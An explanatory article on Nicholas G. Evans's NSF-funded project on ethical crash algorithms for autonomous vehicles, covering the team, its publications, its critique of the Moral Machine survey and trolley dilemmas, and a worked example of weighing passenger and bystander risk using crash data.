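# Nicholas G. Evans's NSF project on ethical algorithms for autonomous vehicles

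## The grant, the team and what they set out to do

"Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles" was a three-year research project at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. The philosopher Nicholas G. Evans led it, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported it with $556,650. The project concerned how autonomous vehicles (AVs), which are driven by software, should behave when lives are at risk. Evans and his colleagues planned to turn ethical theories into rules that a programmer could code, and then estimate how many deaths and injuries would occur on roads where cars followed those rules.

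Human drivers seldom really choose whom to endanger. Someone who comes upon a stopped car on the highway brakes or swerves on instinct, and other people do not usually blame a driver for a reflex. Autonomous vehicles differ because "robots don't have instincts," as Evans put it in Metro US's *How a philosophy professor is tackling the ethical questions of self-driving cars*. Brennen (2018), in *Everything about cars is changing*, quotes him as saying, "We have to program in what happens when there's no time to think." Engineers decide in advance which way the car will swerve, when they have time to consider which way is right. They can't avoid the decision by leaving it out of the program, since a car that only ever brakes in a straight line still puts some people in danger and spares others.

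Philosophers usually approach such choices through the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which one must choose between letting several people die and acting so that one other person dies. According to Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Caars?*, Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 and paired it with the case of a judge who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill many. Most people think the driver of a runaway trolley should steer towards the track with fewer people on it, but they are appalled by the judge. Foot asked why people judge the two cases differently when both actions would reduce the number of deaths.

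In the project's work, a crash algorithm is the rule by which an AV chooses among manoeuvres when it can no longer avoid all harm. Partiality is how far an agent may favour its own interests over those of others. Here the agent is the car, acting on its passenger's behalf. Partiality can be pictured as a weight, *w*. Suppose a manoeuvre exposes the passenger to expected harm *p* and everybody else to expected harm *q*, and the car picks the manoeuvre with the lowest value of *wp* + *q*. With *w* = 1 the car is impartial. With *w* = 2 it will accept up to two units of harm to others to spare its passenger one, and as *w* grows without limit the car protects its passenger however much harm others suffer. Some ethical theories cannot be expressed this way, which was one of the difficulties the team took on.

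### The two aims

The award number is SES-1734521, where SES stands for NSF's Division of Social and Economic Sciences. CPS-VO's *Standard Grant*, an entry on an online hub for research into computer-controlled physical systems, gives the award period as July 2017 to June 2020. In the abstract, the team gives the example of a vehicle that detects an unavoidable crash and must hit either a crowded bus or a lone motorcyclist. This is in effect a trolley problem, although members of the team later argued against basing the ethics of AVs on such cases.

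The first aim was to produce ethical algorithms. The team would review the literature on how AVs already make decisions, then develop what the abstract calls "conceptual, algorithmic representations of ethical behavior" that others could convert into computer code. The team therefore promised a specification precise enough to program, but not software running in a car.

In *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*, Goldhill describes how the algorithm would depend on the ethical theory behind it. Utilitarians hold that all lives have equal moral weight, so a utilitarian algorithm would assign the same value to passengers and pedestrians. Other philosophers believe in a duty to protect oneself. An algorithm based on that view might give the passenger extra value and let the car swerve to save its occupant even if this endangered a pedestrian, provided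 the car was not programmed to harm people intentionally.

Evans sketched one such algorithm when the university announced the grant. Webster (2017), in *Asst. Prof. Nicholas Evans to Lead $556,000 Study*, reports his example of a self-driving car heading for a school bus. The car first rules out every option that would harm its own passenger, then chooses the remaining option that does least harm to the bus and the people in it. Evans conceded that this is too simple, because most people would accept a minor injury to the passenger if it prevented serious injuries to 20 or 30 schoolchildren. Taken literally, the rule sets *w* at infinity, so avoiding a sprained wrist in the car takes priority over preventing any number of deaths on the bus. A usable version needs a threshold for how severe and how likely an injury the car may impose on its passenger to protect the people on the bus. Setting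 that threshold sensibly requires some idea of the injuries each manoeuvre is likely to cause.

Evans pointed out to Webster that a car following the impartial rule of minimising deaths would run its lone occupant off the road to spare a car with two people in it, and that people are less likely to buy a vehicle that might kill them on purpose.

Pamela Robinson, a philosopher who had joined the team at Lowell by late 2018, told Pacific Standard that engineers could code a prohibition such as never taking an action that harms a person, even if the machine then allows people to come to harm. She thought theories that judge an act by the agent's intentions or character could not be coded until machines became far more sophisticated. She added that ethical theories tend to assume that one knows who will die, whereas a car has only probabilities. The first aim therefore suited theories that judge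 acts by their outcomes or forbid specific kinds of action, and even these had to be extended to cover risk.

Evans did not plan to choose the best of them. He told Goldhill he hoped the results would let buyers and manufacturers decide for themselves. In early 2018 he was not working with any car company, though he wanted to once he had something to show.

The second aim was to find out how the algorithms would affect traffic and public health. According to CPS-VO, the team would feed them into models of injury severity and crash frequency, under a range of traffic conditions and with different shares of AVs among the vehicles on the road. It would then model the expected benefit to public health, starting from models of triage, which medical staff use to decide whom to treat first when time and supplies are short.

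Evans gave Metro US an example that shows why the share of AVs on the road matters. Something heavy falls off a truck. The AV behind it can stop in time, but a human driver is tailgating the AV and will probably hit it. If the AV brakes more gently, the tailgater can stop too, but the AV's passenger runs a greater risk of hitting the object. Evans proposed to treat the effect of each policy as a rate, such as the number of extra deaths to expect if the car ignores the tailgater. That rate depends on how many following drivers are human, and the problem would largely disappear on a road full of AVs that keep their distance.

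Evans told Goldhill that two theories might save equal numbers of lives, but that the people who die might be mostly over 50 with one and mostly under 30 with the other. Society would then have to discuss whom it is willing to expose to risk.

Evans expected AVs to become much safer than human drivers in the long run, since they cannot get drunk or tired, but he did not assume they already were. In 2018 he compared the American rate of 1.18 road deaths per 100 million miles with three deaths in roughly 20 million miles of autonomous driving, and told Brennen that the machines were doing worse. Human drivers would average about a quarter of a death over that distance, but the comparison is shaky because three deaths are very few to estimate a rate from, and two of the three crashes Brennen mentions involved Teslas on Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver. Little could be learned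 about AV safety from the record at the time, which was a reason for modelling.

Both aims included training. Undergraduate and graduate engineering students were to take part in the research, a summer intensive would bring students together with the team and invited scholars, and a postdoctoral fellow would work on AV ethics and help run the project. NSF also asked the team to look at cybersecurity. Webster notes that hackers could already get into ordinary cars through unsecured Bluetooth and Wi-Fi ports, and that an attack on a whole fleet of self-driving cars could be much more dangerous. Evans told Goldhill that ethical rules create another vulnerability, because someone who knows that a car will swerve to spare pedestrians, even if that harms its passenger, could hurt the passenger just by stepping into the road. The team's questions also covered the role insurers might play in designing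 algorithms, and privacy, since an AV stores location data and camera images.

### The team

Evans was an assistant professor of philosophy who taught engineering ethics and worked on emerging technologies, including drones. The philosopher Heidi Furey and the civil engineer Yuanchang Xie, both colleagues at Lowell, joined him at the start. Ryan Jenkins, an assistant professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University, also took part. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, supplied the expertise in public-health modelling. *Professor Discusses Ethics of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Keidel, 2018) names Rocco Casagrande as the firm's member of the team.

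Furey changed jobs just as the grant began. Her staff profile, *Heidi Furey*, lists her as a lecturer at Lowell from 2015 to 2017 and as an assistant professor at Manhattan College in New York from 2017. That explains why Bolkan's *Researchers Land Nearly $600,000 to Study Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* counts Manhattan College among the institutions behind the project, while Lowell's announcement does not. Furey told Keidel that she had come to the subject as a teacher, looking for an example that would persuade engineering students that philosophers' abstract questions bear on real problems. She then became convinced that philosophers ought to be working with engineers on this problem.

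Xie handled the traffic simulation using PTV VISSIM, a commercial program that models the movements of individual vehicles. He wanted to see how AVs could balance safety against efficiency, especially on freeway ramps and at intersections, where an extremely cautious car holds up everybody behind it. He had doubts about a popular vision in which connected cars weave through an intersection without stopping. He said this would frighten passengers and leave pedestrians and cyclists with no way to cross. He preferred traffic signals that detect approaching cars from a distance and adjust to them, or guide them onto another route.

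Robinson became the first author of the team's main paper. The grant provided for a postdoctoral fellow, and she may well have held that post, though *Pacific Standard* describes her only as a philosopher on the team. Thomas Powers of the University of Delaware was also an author. He had been writing since 2006 about the prospects for a "Kantian machine", one that would follow moral rules in the manner of Immanuel Kant instead of adding up outcomes. His curriculum vitae lists the joint paper among his publications but not the grant under his research funding, so he probably joined later as a collaborator.

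### What the team published

The first aim led to *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a ten-page article in an engineering journal, *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. Its ten authors include everyone named above, with Evans as corresponding author, and NSF's public repository lists the paper under the award's number. They present the Data-Theories Method, which combines crash data with ethical theory, apply it to three scenarios, and compare what different views of partiality imply in each. They describe the result as a proof of principle that offers guidance for designing algorithms. The paper achieves the core of the proposal's first aim in a modest form, as a method with three worked examples.

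Furey and Hill (2020) also credit the grant in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. Scott Hill, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, was not an original member of the team. In this short paper, they attack the Moral Machine, MIT's online survey in which visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in two-option crash scenarios. The award abstract included no plan for such a critique, and the survey's main results came out in 2018, more than a year into the project.

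The grant also paid for a workshop at the 2019 Autonomous Vehicles Symposium in Orlando, Florida, on 15 and 16 July. Evans and Casagrande opened it with early work on modelling ethical decisions from crash data. The talks that followed went well beyond crashes. Katherine Evans, who is not the project's leader, asked what an AV ought not to know about the people around it. Geoff Keeling considered how careful a car should be when it cannot tell whether an object is a pedestrian. Johannes Himmelreich argued for letting passengers adjust some of a car's priorities, using a single dial rather than one for each conflict of values. Duncan Purves compared public attitudes to AVs with attitudes to autonomous weapons. Others spoke on consumer trust, non-Western ethics, design methods for engineers, congestion, and the truck and taxi drivers who stand to lose their jobs. The organisers later published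 an account of the sessions. The workshop was a professional meeting and did not replace the student summer intensive in the proposal, but its programme did include early-career scholars.

Evans developed the subject further in a 2022 book chapter on how AVs distribute risk among road users. The chapter addresses the same concerns as the project but does not report the traffic or health modelling described in the grant.

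That modelling is the largest gap in the project's published work. There appear to be no published results from Xie's simulations, no comparison of the algorithms at different shares of AVs, and no public-health model built on triage. There also appears to be no published work from the project on cybersecurity, which Evans had described to Goldhill as a matter for further research. Some of the work on injury severity seems to have moved into the first aim. Robinson told Pacific Standard in 2018 that the team was studying the injuries to expect from different kinds of crash so that it could design algorithms that reduce overall harm. On 10 July 2020, ten days after the grant's listed end date, *Asst. Prof. of Philosophy Nicholas Evans Wins $209K Grant from Bioethics Institute* (Webster, 2020) already listed the project among Evans's previous research.

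## Why the team rejected trolley dilemmas and preference surveys

When the project began in 2017, the best-known research on AV ethics consisted of public surveys about whom a car should spare. Members of the team thought this was a poor way to decide how cars should behave. Evans and Casagrande argued against it in their keynote at the 2019 workshop, Robinson criticised it in an interview, and Furey attacked it in the paper she wrote with Hill. Their arguments differ, and Furey and Hill rely on a kind of evidence that Evans and Casagrande dismissed in their keynote.

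### The Moral Machine and the social dilemma

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In their manuscript of the paper, they report over 2.3 million participants.

Each dilemma shows a car that will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another group if it swerves. A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 test the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number, with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomises whether one group is inside the car, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. These nine factors yield about 26 million possible dilemmas.

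The researchers estimated the effect of each factor while averaging over the others. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for old ones. Since one group always survives, visitors must have spared the young in roughly three out of four dilemmas between young and old. They also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They more weakly favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

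Three members of the same group, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, had already described what they called the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. Their 2016 paper, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints with annotations, reports six online studies with 1,928 American participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, approval dropped to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

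For themselves, though, people preferred cars that protected their passengers. In the third study, participants rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to save more people. Regulation also appeared to discourage buyers. In the sixth study, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without a government rule requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Everybody gains when other people's cars minimise deaths, but each buyer has a reason not to own such a car. Bonnefon's team feared that a compulsory rule could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of safer cars. These were stated intentions from 2015, and the team warned that the gap might not last.

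### The keynote's two objections

Evans and Casagrande first objected that such surveys limit the choice to two outcomes, whatever other options the car has. A real car can brake with varying force and steer at many angles, and each combination carries its own chances of injury. In their example of the tailgating driver, the car has to choose how hard to brake. A respondent who chooses between three dead passengers and three dead pedestrians gives no opinion on a manoeuvre that would probably bruise all six. Awad and colleagues concede part of this objection. Their scenarios assume that the car knows for certain who everyone is and who will die, which they call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the study manageable.

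The keynote's second objection was that surveys only show preferences, whereas ethical guidance requires considered reasons for what a car should do. Most visitors would save an executive before a homeless person, but that gives an engineer no reason to build a car that does the same. Robinson told Pacific Standard, "We don't call people up and then survey them." She worried that publicity for the Moral Machine would encourage moral relativism by suggesting that whatever values a group holds are the right ones for it. Philosophers outside the project had similar complaints. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes John Harris's view that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoons. Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, adds that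 the format invites prejudice, because a visitor who knows only that one person is a doctor and the other is homeless has no other basis for choosing.

The team later raised a further doubt, that people might prefer something else once they had information about the real risks.

Awad and colleagues ran their survey to gauge public expectations and did not claim that the majority is right. They reasoned that if ethicists agreed on a solution and citizens rejected it, people would refuse the cars and the ethicists' work would be useless. They told policymakers not to treat the results as final, partly because the participants selected themselves. They also discussed a German ethics commission that in 2017 rejected any distinction by personal features such as age. Without calling the commission wrong, they said a government adopting its rule should be ready to explain it to a public that wants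 to spare children.

This is a sensible use of a survey, and Robinson accepted the underlying point. She told Pacific Standard that designers have to work with what people are willing to do, since cars that nobody wants won't benefit anyone. Preferences can show whether a policy is workable, even if they can't show that it is right. The keynote's second objection is strong only against someone who would program the car directly from survey results.

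### The voting system

Furey and Hill consider the objection that they take the Moral Machine too seriously, since it was only meant to start a conversation. In reply, they point out that members of the Moral Machine project have built an algorithm that uses the survey data to make decisions.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), including Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, describe this algorithm in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They say that the website's original purpose was to understand how people decide, and that their own work began when they realised the data could also automate decisions. The system uses 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people to learn a model of each voter's preferences, then combines these models into one for the whole population. When a car meets a dilemma, the combined model predicts how the population would rank the available outcomes,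 and a voting rule chooses one.

In the version they built, each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*), which is a weighted sum of features such as the number of victims and their ages. Voters' scores for *x* vary around that average in a bell curve with variance ½. The difference between the scores of two outcomes then has variance 1, so the predicted share of voters who prefer *a* to *b* is Φ(μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average score of *a* is one point higher, about 84% prefer it. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest average score is among the winners under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The car can therefore compute one score for each outcome and choose the highest,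 without simulating an election.

This partly answers the keynote's first objection, because the system can rank any finite number of outcomes even though the voters compared only two at a time. But somebody still has to work out which outcomes are available. And because the voters compared only deaths that were certain to happen, their answers give no basis for weighing a one-in-five chance of a broken leg against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death.

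On the second objection, Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. It should cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most voters share, such as the one against homeless people, would still affect the result. Noothigattu and colleagues limit the damage by holding the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled the matter, so a legal ban on distinguishing by age would apply before any vote. The MIT Media Lab describes the system as a proof of concept, but Furey and Hill are right that it is more than a conversation starter.

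### Large Man, Children and Seatbelt

Furey and Hill's main argument is against the social dilemma, which arises only if the morally right car is the one that minimises deaths and buyers don't want that car. They use three cases to dispute the first assumption.

In Large Man, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a very large man onto the tracks, where his body will stop it. Most philosophers and most other people think it is wrong to push him, so they do not believe that saving the greater number is always right. But a car that swerves into a wall to avoid pedestrians does not use its passenger's body to stop anything. The pedestrians would be just as safe if the passenger survived. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Basl and Behrends, 2020) offers a closer parallel, in which a runaway AV with nobody inside is heading for five pedestrians,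 and the only way to stop it is for a second AV, carrying one passenger, to ram it. Large Man may help us decide what the second AV should do, but it is little help with an ordinary swerve.

In the thought experiment Children, a trolley will kill five strangers unless you pull a lever that diverts it towards your own four children. Most people agree that you may leave the lever alone, which Furey and Hill take to show that we owe more to family than to strangers. But Children also changes the net number of lives saved by pulling the lever, from four in the original trolley problem to one. Some people might hesitate to pull it even if the four were strangers. It is also unclear whether a parent's permission to favor their children extends to a manufacturer, which is not related to anyone in the car. A manufacturer may have special duties to its customers, but that claim requires a separate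 argument.

In Seatbelt, an AV that can't stop will hit a vehicle whose occupant isn't wearing a seatbelt unless it swerves into one whose occupant is. The belted person is more likely to survive, so an AV that minimises deaths will hit the person who took precautions. Furey and Hill think this seems immoral because it matters whether we encourage recklessness. Robinson gave Pacific Standard a similar example with two cyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. She said there is some reason to hit the cyclist with the helmet in a single crash, to minimise the harm, but if cars did so repeatedly, people might stop wearing helmets.

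Robinson's version suggests that Seatbelt is not a counterexample to utilitarianism, because a utilitarian who counts the injuries that follow when people give up helmets can also reject the rule. The case does undermine minimising deaths one crash at a time. Jaques makes the same point about age. If every car were programmed to hit an old person rather than a child, supermarket car parks would become too dangerous for old people to go shopping. Jaques calls an algorithm "a policy", and people judging a single crash don't see the policy's cumulative effects.

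Furey and Hill conclude from the three cases that manufacturers need not choose between cars that behave morally and cars that the public will accept. Neither of them accepts utilitarianism, but they don't propose a theory to replace it. They compare moral theories to general relativity and quantum mechanics, which contradict each other, though physicists use each where it works best. They imagine a critic asking how to program such a mix of theories. In reply they suggest an "ugly disjunctive rule", meaning a list of different conditions for different situations, and admit that they are not computer scientists.

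They also complain that the Moral Machine leaves details unclear. One character carries a medical symbol, and when one author asked relatives to take the survey, some thought the character was a doctor and others thought it was a patient.

Furey and Hill overstate their case when they say the Moral Machine survey presents only examples that favour counting lives. Its scenarios included people who break rules, and Awad and colleagues found a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally. The preference was about equally strong in all three cultural clusters of countries they identified. This finding does, however, support Furey and Hill's belief that people care about more than the number of lives saved.

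Bonnefon's team also came close to testing Children. In the third study, participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them than when they imagined themselves alone, but the average stayed on the moral side of the midpoint, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66 out of 100. They still didn't want to buy the car. Furey and Hill cite the paper but do not discuss this result. They could reply that considering Large Man and Seatbelt might have changed the participants' answers, but they report no experiment that would show it.

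Evans told Webster in 2017 that he expected buyers to avoid cars that might kill them on purpose, but thought most people would accept a minor injury to protect a busload of children. Furey and Hill can agree with both statements. But to rule out a conflict between morality and buyers' preferences, they would have to show that morality never requires passengers to accept more risk than buyers will tolerate. Their cases show only that it requires passengers to accept less risk than strictly minimising deaths would.

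Furey and Hill's argument also doesn't fit easily with the keynote's. Evans and Casagrande held that preferences are no guide to what a car should do, whereas Furey and Hill treat widely shared intuitions as evidence about morality and mainly object that the Moral Machine collected a poor sample of them.

### What simplified dilemmas are good for

Using three more trolley dilemmas to attack trolley dilemmas may seem inconsistent, and the project's own summary on CPS-VO also relies on one, the choice between the bus and the motorcyclist. Keeling, who spoke at the team's workshop, offers the best defence of both. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), he argues that such cases isolate the features of an action that make it right or wrong, whether or not a car will ever encounter them. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes fairly well how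 pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases, even though no real gas is ideal.

Keeling offers a counterexample to the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters in a crash. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The AV can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him but deflect the skid. If avoiding harm is all that matters, the AV must accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so there must be a morally relevant difference between doing harm and allowing it. Furey and Hill also use Large Man as a counterexample to a theory, and there is nothing inconsistent in that.

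Keeling also responds to the complaint that real crashes involve uncertainty. On the standard account of decisions under risk, a car should choose the action with the highest expected value, Σ *cr*(ω)*u*(*x*). Here *cr*(ω) is how probable the car takes a possible situation ω to be, and *u*(*x*) is the moral value of the outcome *x* that the action would have in it. Trolley cases help to settle what makes an outcome better or worse, which one has to know before calculating an expected value, though they don't help with the probabilities. The argument works if the same features matter in the same way under risk as they do when outcomes are certain, which Keeling assumes unless given a good reason not to.

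But Keeling opposes programming cars with verdicts from trolley dilemmas. He thinks algorithms that take such dilemmas as input and return permitted actions make implausible assumptions about what information the car has and fit badly with how engineers build its software. He thinks philosophers should instead explain what matters morally, to inform a design process that includes engineers and other interested parties. This counts against the voting system and, to some extent, against the project's own first aim of writing ethical algorithms for crashes.

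Basl and Behrends explain why a correct verdict on a dilemma may be a bad instruction for a car. AVs rely on machine learning, so designers influence what a car does in one situation by choosing its training examples, which also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose two programmers both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car on unavoidable crashes, but the other replies that this could make it worse at ordinary driving and cause more crashes. If the second is right, they should leave unavoidable crashes out of the training data, even if the car will then sometimes hit five people instead of one. Nyholm thinks the comparison with trolley cases is useful even where it fails, because working out the differences helps clarify what matters in real crashes.

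Researchers have kept using the survey. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) responds to criticism of forced choices by adding a third option, a rule that treats all lives equally, to the usual choice between passengers and pedestrians. Participants can choose another principle but still can't choose from a range of manoeuvres. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures language models' alignment with people by the distance between a model's nine preferences and the survey's human averages. By that measure, a model that did not rank people by social status would score worse, although Awad and colleagues never presented those averages as a moral standard.

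*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes that AVs learn ethics directly from human preference signals, the approach that Evans and Casagrande rejected. It describes the inconsistency that Bonnefon's team found as a feature of moral reasoning, not a failure. A car trained this way would still need a way to choose between what people want from other people's cars and what they want from their own.

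## Combining crash data with ethical theories

The team estimated what each of the car's options would do to the people on the road and then reasoned about the results, rather than using a survey. Evans's 2017 rule for the school bus was a crude version of this approach. He told Webster that computers sort through thousands of possibilities and use programmed rules to discard 99.99% of them. His rule discarded every option that would harm the passenger. He thought at the time that it was too simple, because under it the car could not risk even a minor injury to the passenger to spare the children serious ones.

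The rule has another problem when the car has to account for probabilities. Almost every option in an emergency carries some risk to the passenger, so a car that rejects all such options has nothing left to choose from. It could choose the option safest for the passenger and use the risk to other people only to break ties, but exact ties will be rare, so that risk would seldom affect the choice.

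### How the method works

In the Data-Theories Method, designers start with a specific road situation and list what the car could do. They use crash data to estimate the likely injuries from each manoeuvre, then apply ethical theories to those estimates. Robinson and her colleagues follow these steps in all three scenarios of *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data*.

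For any manoeuvre, the chance of a serious injury is the chance that it leads to a crash multiplied by the chance that such a crash seriously injures someone. Traffic researchers can estimate both from naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars record what happens. Evans and Casagrande used such data in their 2019 keynote and argued for parametric models, whose adjustable quantities let a designer explore many versions of a case instead of settling one.

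### The tailgater in numbers

The table uses invented numbers, not results from the paper, to illustrate Evans's case of the tailgated AV and the load that falls off a truck. The middle columns give the chance of serious injury to the passenger and to other people. The score is the passenger's chance times the partiality weight *w*, plus the others' chance, and the lowest score is best.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Others | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 2 | Score at *w* = 5 |
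| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Brake gently | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Swerve towards a cyclist | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Slow down early | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.065 | 0.14 |

If early slowing is not an option, an impartial car (*w* = 1) brakes gently, which gives the tailgater room to stop. At *w* = 2 the car swerves towards the cyclist, and at *w* = 5 it brakes hard and the tailgater probably hits it. The car's choice changes where two options have equal scores. Gentle braking ties with swerving when 0.06*w* + 0.01 = 0.03*w* + 0.06, which gives a *w* of about 1.7, and swerving ties with hard braking at *w* = 4. Three designers who agree about every risk could therefore build cars that behave differently if they count the passenger as 1.5, three and five strangers respectively.

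Now suppose the AV's sensors detect the load coming loose a second before a human driver would. The car starts to slow at once with its brake lights on, so the tailgater has longer to react. Early slowing is better than swerving for both the passenger and the others, so swerving is no longer the best choice at any weight. Early slowing is also better than gentle braking when *w* is above about 0.14, and better than hard braking until *w* reaches 17. All three designers now choose early slowing. Someone would choose differently only if they counted the passenger as less than about a seventh of a stranger or as more than 17 strangers.

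Even people who want the car to protect only its passenger, or only others, would lose little if it slowed early. The passenger's risk would be 2.5%, compared with 2% if the car braked hard, and the risk to other people would be 1.5%, compared with 1% if it braked gently.

Theories that don't use a weight can lead to the same choice. For example, a repaired version of Evans's 2017 rule lets the car expose its passenger to at most a 4% chance of serious injury and, within that limit, requires it to do the least harm to others. Under this rule, the car swerves at the cyclist if slowing early isn't an option, and slows early if it is. A rule against steering at bystanders would forbid the swerve but allow slowing down.

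### The paper's conclusions

Robinson and her colleagues conclude that AVs may sometimes have options that human drivers lack, so an AV that imitated the most ethical human driver would not always do the right thing. In the example, an impartial human driver's best option is to brake gently, which scores 0.07. An AV that copied this driver would miss a better option, which scores 0.04.

This qualifies Robinson's 2018 comment to Pacific Standard that if people don't find a case hard when a human is driving, there is some reason to think a similar case won't be hard for an AV. Two cases can look alike to an observer even though the AV has one more option than the human driver. In the same interview, Robinson asked whether AVs should bear more of the burden of moral decisions because they can act faster.

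Participants at the 2019 workshop wanted to go further and have the AV deal with the tailgater before anything fell off a truck. The AV could slow down to reduce the danger of a bad collision, or speed up to get out of the way. But slowing down holds up traffic and speeding up may break the speed limit, so these options also raise ethical questions. Some emergencies would still happen even if the car acted early.

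The paper also concludes that a fuller understanding of the car's choices and their consequences can reduce disagreement between ethical theories and help people find compromises. The tailgater example shows how this can happen, but its invented numbers include an option that is nearly the best for everybody, which a real emergency may not offer. More data can even create disagreement. If the designers believed that gentle braking put the passenger at only a 2% risk, they would all choose it from the original three options, since no other would be safer for anyone. They would disagree once they learned that the risk is 6%. Three scenarios can show that data sometimes reduce disagreement between theories, but they can't show how often this happens.

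Physics can also shorten the list of options. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that it is always least risky for a car in a trolley-style dilemma to brake in a straight line rather than swerve. The argument is based on the dynamics of braking and tyre traction, and on how little the car will know about its surroundings. If Davnall is right, a designer can rule out swerving without consulting any ethical theory. In the tailgater case, designers would still have to choose between hard and gentle braking, and so decide how much risk to the passenger to accept for the tailgater's sake. With only those two options, the car brakes gently up to a *w* of 2.25 and hard above it.

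The remaining conclusion is that people may express preferences in thought experiments that they would not hold once they knew the real risks. Krügel similarly complains that the wider debate still relies mostly on dilemmas whose outcomes are certain. Someone who refuses to buy a car that would kill them to save ten pedestrians might well accept a car that raises their own risk from 2% to 2.5% and lowers a stranger's from 10% to 1.5%. This is plausible, but modelling crashes can't confirm a claim about psychology. To test it, a researcher would have to ask the same people both questions and see whether their answers changed.

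### Whether the crash data are good enough

Most crash records describe cars driven by people. Some of their data, such as how badly a given impact injures a passenger, should carry over to AVs, since passengers are just as vulnerable when software is driving. The probability of a crash is less certain to carry over, because it depends on how the AV drives and how people respond to it.

Rear-end collisions, the kind that matters in the tailgater case, are a good example. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) reports that another vehicle hit the AV from behind in 73% of crashes involving AVs in autonomous mode in California. Human-driven cars are hit from behind at about a fifth of the AVs' rate. Much of the difference may arise because companies test AVs largely in cities, but a designer who estimated the tailgater's risk directly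 from human drivers' crash records could still be badly wrong.

Records of AV crashes would avoid this problem, but there are far fewer of them. Goodall (2021), in *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles*, cites Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a fleet of 100 AVs would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate of fatal crashes is the same as the national average. A bigger fleet would take less time, but the Data-Theories Method needs separate estimates for braking hard in front of a car and for swerving towards a bicycle, not just an overall rate.

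There is some evidence that this level of detail matters. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which predicts injuries in crashes of automated driving systems, found that severity was most strongly associated with a combination of how the vehicles were moving, what the AV hit and the setting. The other vehicle's movement was one of the main factors distinguishing crashes with minor injuries from those with none. A formula based on a single factor such as speed would therefore be a poor substitute for separate estimates. The study also cites 2019 work by Wang and Li that linked severity to driving mode, among other factors. Injury rates from human-driven crashes may therefore not apply exactly to AVs, even for the same type of crash.

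The crash reports are incomplete. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 970 reports of AV crashes in California. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped AV were the largest class, at 27.4%. The reports scored 0.97 on average for the broad context of a crash but only 0.48 for its finer details. The method depends on those finer details, such as how close the tailgater was and how hard the AV braked. In *Filling Voids and Fixing Problems in Autonomous Vehicle Algorithms*, Evans gave Partan an even subtler case, in which an AV overtaking a truck shifts within its lane and gets closer to a driver on the other side. Few crash reports are likely to record such a shift.

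Many crashes are never recorded. Goodall cites estimates that people fail to report 15% of injury crashes and 24% of crashes that only damage property, and that police hear about another 9% and 24%, respectively, but don't log them. Suppose a database holds 100 injury crashes and 300 damage-only crashes, so a quarter of the recorded crashes injured someone. If the unreported and unlogged percentages can be added together, the true numbers are about 132 and 577, which means fewer than a fifth of crashes injured anyone and the database overstates how often crashes cause injury.

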